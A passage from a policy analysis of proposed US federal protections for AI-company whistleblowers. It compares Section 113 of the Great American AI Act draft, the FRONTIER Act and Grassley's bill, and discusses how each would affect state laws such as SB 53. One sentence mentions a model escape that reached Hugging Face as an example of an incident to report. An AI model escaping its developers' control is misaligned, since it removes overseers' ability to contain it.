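The employee could first point to the word "other", which suggests that the drafters meant to protect something besides reports of AI violations. Courts also usually try to give every phrase in a statute some effect, and the cross-reference would have very little if it helped only federal employees. Section 113 restrains employers that are "persons" engaged in commerce, and the standard federal definition of a person lists individuals and various kinds of business but not the government.

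The company could answer that the paragraph protects disclosures by federal employees and applicants for federal jobs, so an engineer at a private company cannot make a disclosure "under" it. It could add that the employee's reading would also let a chemical plant worker use Section 113 to report a leaking tank, because the section is not limited to AI companies and the paragraph on danger is not limited to AI. On that reading, Congress would have created a general private-sector whistleblower law through a cross-reference in an AI bill, which seems unlikely. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the section as protecting people who report "a violation of federal AI law" and does not mention danger.

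The company would probably win. Even if it didn't, few employees would risk their careers on protection that depends on a cross-reference. The drafters could remove the doubt by adding Grassley's clause to the definition of an AI violation. Bullock reports that Trahan's office signalled it might be willing to fix the problem.

Bullock also argues that section 113 would add little because state laws, including California's, already protect staff who report violations. Bullock is broadly right about what staff can report, but undervalues the remedies. California's section 1102.5 leaves out contractors, and the state can't stop companies from sending these disputes to private arbitration. In version B, a freelance tester in San Francisco would gain a good deal from section 113.

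### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan turned the core of their draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte) that advice from researchers and civil society had helped improve it. But the sponsors dropped the draft's whistleblower section instead of repairing it, so the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the employee no new protection against retaliation in either version of the test case.

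Obernolte had led the House version of Grassley's bill a year earlier, so he presumably doesn't object to the idea. One possible explanation is that Section 113 had the Labor Department hear complaints, which could have brought another House committee into the negotiations. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the FRONTIER Act went to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology, and is pending in the first.

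The omission is unfortunate because the FRONTIER Act would let officials act on reports of lawful dangers, which they often have no power to do now. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model, including a company's internal use of it, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company had broken no law. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million for each day of each violation.

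The Secretary would need good information to use this power, and some of the best would come from company staff. Suppose an evaluator in San Francisco finds that a model can help an amateur carry out a nerve agent attack. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator's report could lead the Secretary to halt the model's release that day. But the Act would not stop the company from firing the evaluator the next morning, and the evaluator would have to rely on SB 53 or another existing law. Under Grassley's bill, the evaluator would probably have a claim for retaliation, but the agency that received the report might be unable to stop the release. Congress could fix both problems by adding Grassley's protections to the FRONTIER Act.

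The new power probably wouldn't apply in version A, because the Act uses the same thresholds for casualties and damage as SB 53. However, the Act's list of causes is broader and includes helping someone to develop or release a "cyber weapon", so an attack could count even if a human directed it. If the evaluators in version A had expected the attacks on infrastructure to kill hundreds of people, the Secretary might have been able to act.

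### What would happen to state protections

AI staff could lose protection if federal law preempts, or displaces, state law. Congress could displace a state's ban on retaliation, or it could leave the ban in place but displace the duties whose breach staff are allowed to report.

Grassley's bill and the defence amendment would probably not override state bans on retaliation, because an employer can normally obey a federal ban and a state one at the same time.

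The Great American AI Act would go much further, barring states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Laws of general applicability would survive. California's section 1102.5 should therefore remain enforceable, because it applies to employers in every industry. New York's section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act, which protect reports of dangers that break no law, should also remain enforceable. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, confirms that the sponsors meant to preserve general "labor and workplace protections".

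SB 53's whistleblower clause is harder to classify because it is in California's Labor Code but applies only to frontier developers. Trahan's office lists SB 53 among the laws that the draft would "federalize", but California could argue that the clause regulates how a company treats its staff, not how it develops a model.

Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that federal law displaced a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. That reasoning seems to favour the whistleblower clause, since a company can stop punishing its staff without changing how it trains or tests its models.

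If a court disagreed, a safety evaluator in California would lose their clearest right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, and section 113 probably wouldn't replace it. The evaluator could also lose SB 53's anonymous internal reporting channel. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft has no such channel and doesn't require companies to tell staff about their rights.

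#### A narrower preemption clause with a gap in it

The FRONTIER Act would displace state duties only on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It exempts generally applicable laws, so section 1102.5 would again survive. SB 53's ban on retaliation probably would too, because retaliation is not among the three subjects. The anonymous channel is a little less certain to survive, because the Act defines transparency to include a developer's disclosures to any "other person" about how it manages catastrophic risks. A company might argue that this covers the monthly updates it owes to an employee who has made a report.

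The greater danger for staff is that section 1102.5 would survive but leave them with less to report. Suppose the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 March 2027, and an engineer in San Francisco discovered that a large developer was ignoring its published safety framework:

1. Before 1 March 2027, the company is breaking SB 53, and section 1102.5 protects the engineer who reports it.
2. From that date, California can no longer enforce SB 53's duty to follow the framework. Section 1102.5 still applies, but only if there is some other violation to report.
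3. The federal duty to follow a framework need not begin until 1 March 2028. For up to a year, the engineer may have no violation to report.
4. Once the federal duty begins, the company is breaking a federal statute. Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal law, so it protects the engineer again.

California could argue that there would be no gap, because the Act displaces laws that impose "new substantive obligations" and SB 53's duties would be more than a year old by March 2027. But the Act forbids states to "enforce" such laws as well as adopt them, which suggests that it covers existing laws. Congress could avoid the argument by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

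After the first year, staff in California might have more to report than now. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so a company might have to report an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face even if nobody was hurt. Managers who hid the escape would be breaking federal law, and an employee could report that under section 1102.5.

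However, this advantage would last only as long as the federal duties did. The FRONTIER Act's preemption has no expiry date, whereas the earlier draft limited preemption to three years. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold for frontier models, but could not lower it as training becomes more efficient. A company that stayed below the threshold would owe few of the new duties, and states could not impose their own duties on the same subjects.

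A state that wants its protection to last should therefore put it in a general law. If California amended section 1102.5 to cover substantial and specific dangers in every industry, as Illinois did with its own statute, the change would survive either bill. It would also protect the employee in version A without waiting for Congress.

The table compares the four proposals. It assumes that the employee reported to a suitable federal agency.

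| Proposal | Version A: nothing false said | Version B: test results misstated | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably protected | Probably protected | Probably none |
| Defence bill amendment | Probably protected | Probably protected | Probably none |
| Great American AI Act draft | Probably not protected | Probably protected | Displaces laws on model development for three years |
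| FRONTIER Act | No new protection | No new protection | Displaces state duties on three subjects, with no expiry date |

### Why Congress has not passed a law

The first three proposals were all still pending when Sayidali and colleagues compared them on 20 August 2026. None of the four appears to have become law since.

Little of the public opposition has been about whistleblowers. The broader bills have been caught up in a long argument over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Supporters of preemption still want a single national standard. Erin Houchin, a Republican who backed the Great American AI Act, warned that a patchwork of fifty state laws could cause America to fall behind China (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte,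 *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

The draft had opponents on several sides. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026) refused to support it because it did "not meet the enormity of the moment". According to the Canary Institute's post, the commission was preparing its own framework in the hope of a Democratic majority in 2027. The post also reports that two large labour organisations, the AFL-CIO and the American Federation of Teachers, gave the draft a "hard no", and that the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the draft's preemption of state law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found that industry groups also opposed the draft, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict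 requirements on companies.

Grassley's bill avoids most of these disputes, but it has had difficulty getting a vote on its own and may never leave committee. Its supporters could attach it to a broad AI bill, but it may then fail because of a disagreement about state law.

The defence bill is the best way around this problem, because Congress has to finish it anyway and the amendment doesn't depend on the argument over preemption. If negotiators leave the amendment out, the FRONTIER Act is the next best place for it. Its sponsors want Democratic votes for preemption, and in return they could offer protection for workers who report dangers, which would burden the companies little. The sponsors should copy Grassley's definition of a violation rather than the one in their own earlier draft.
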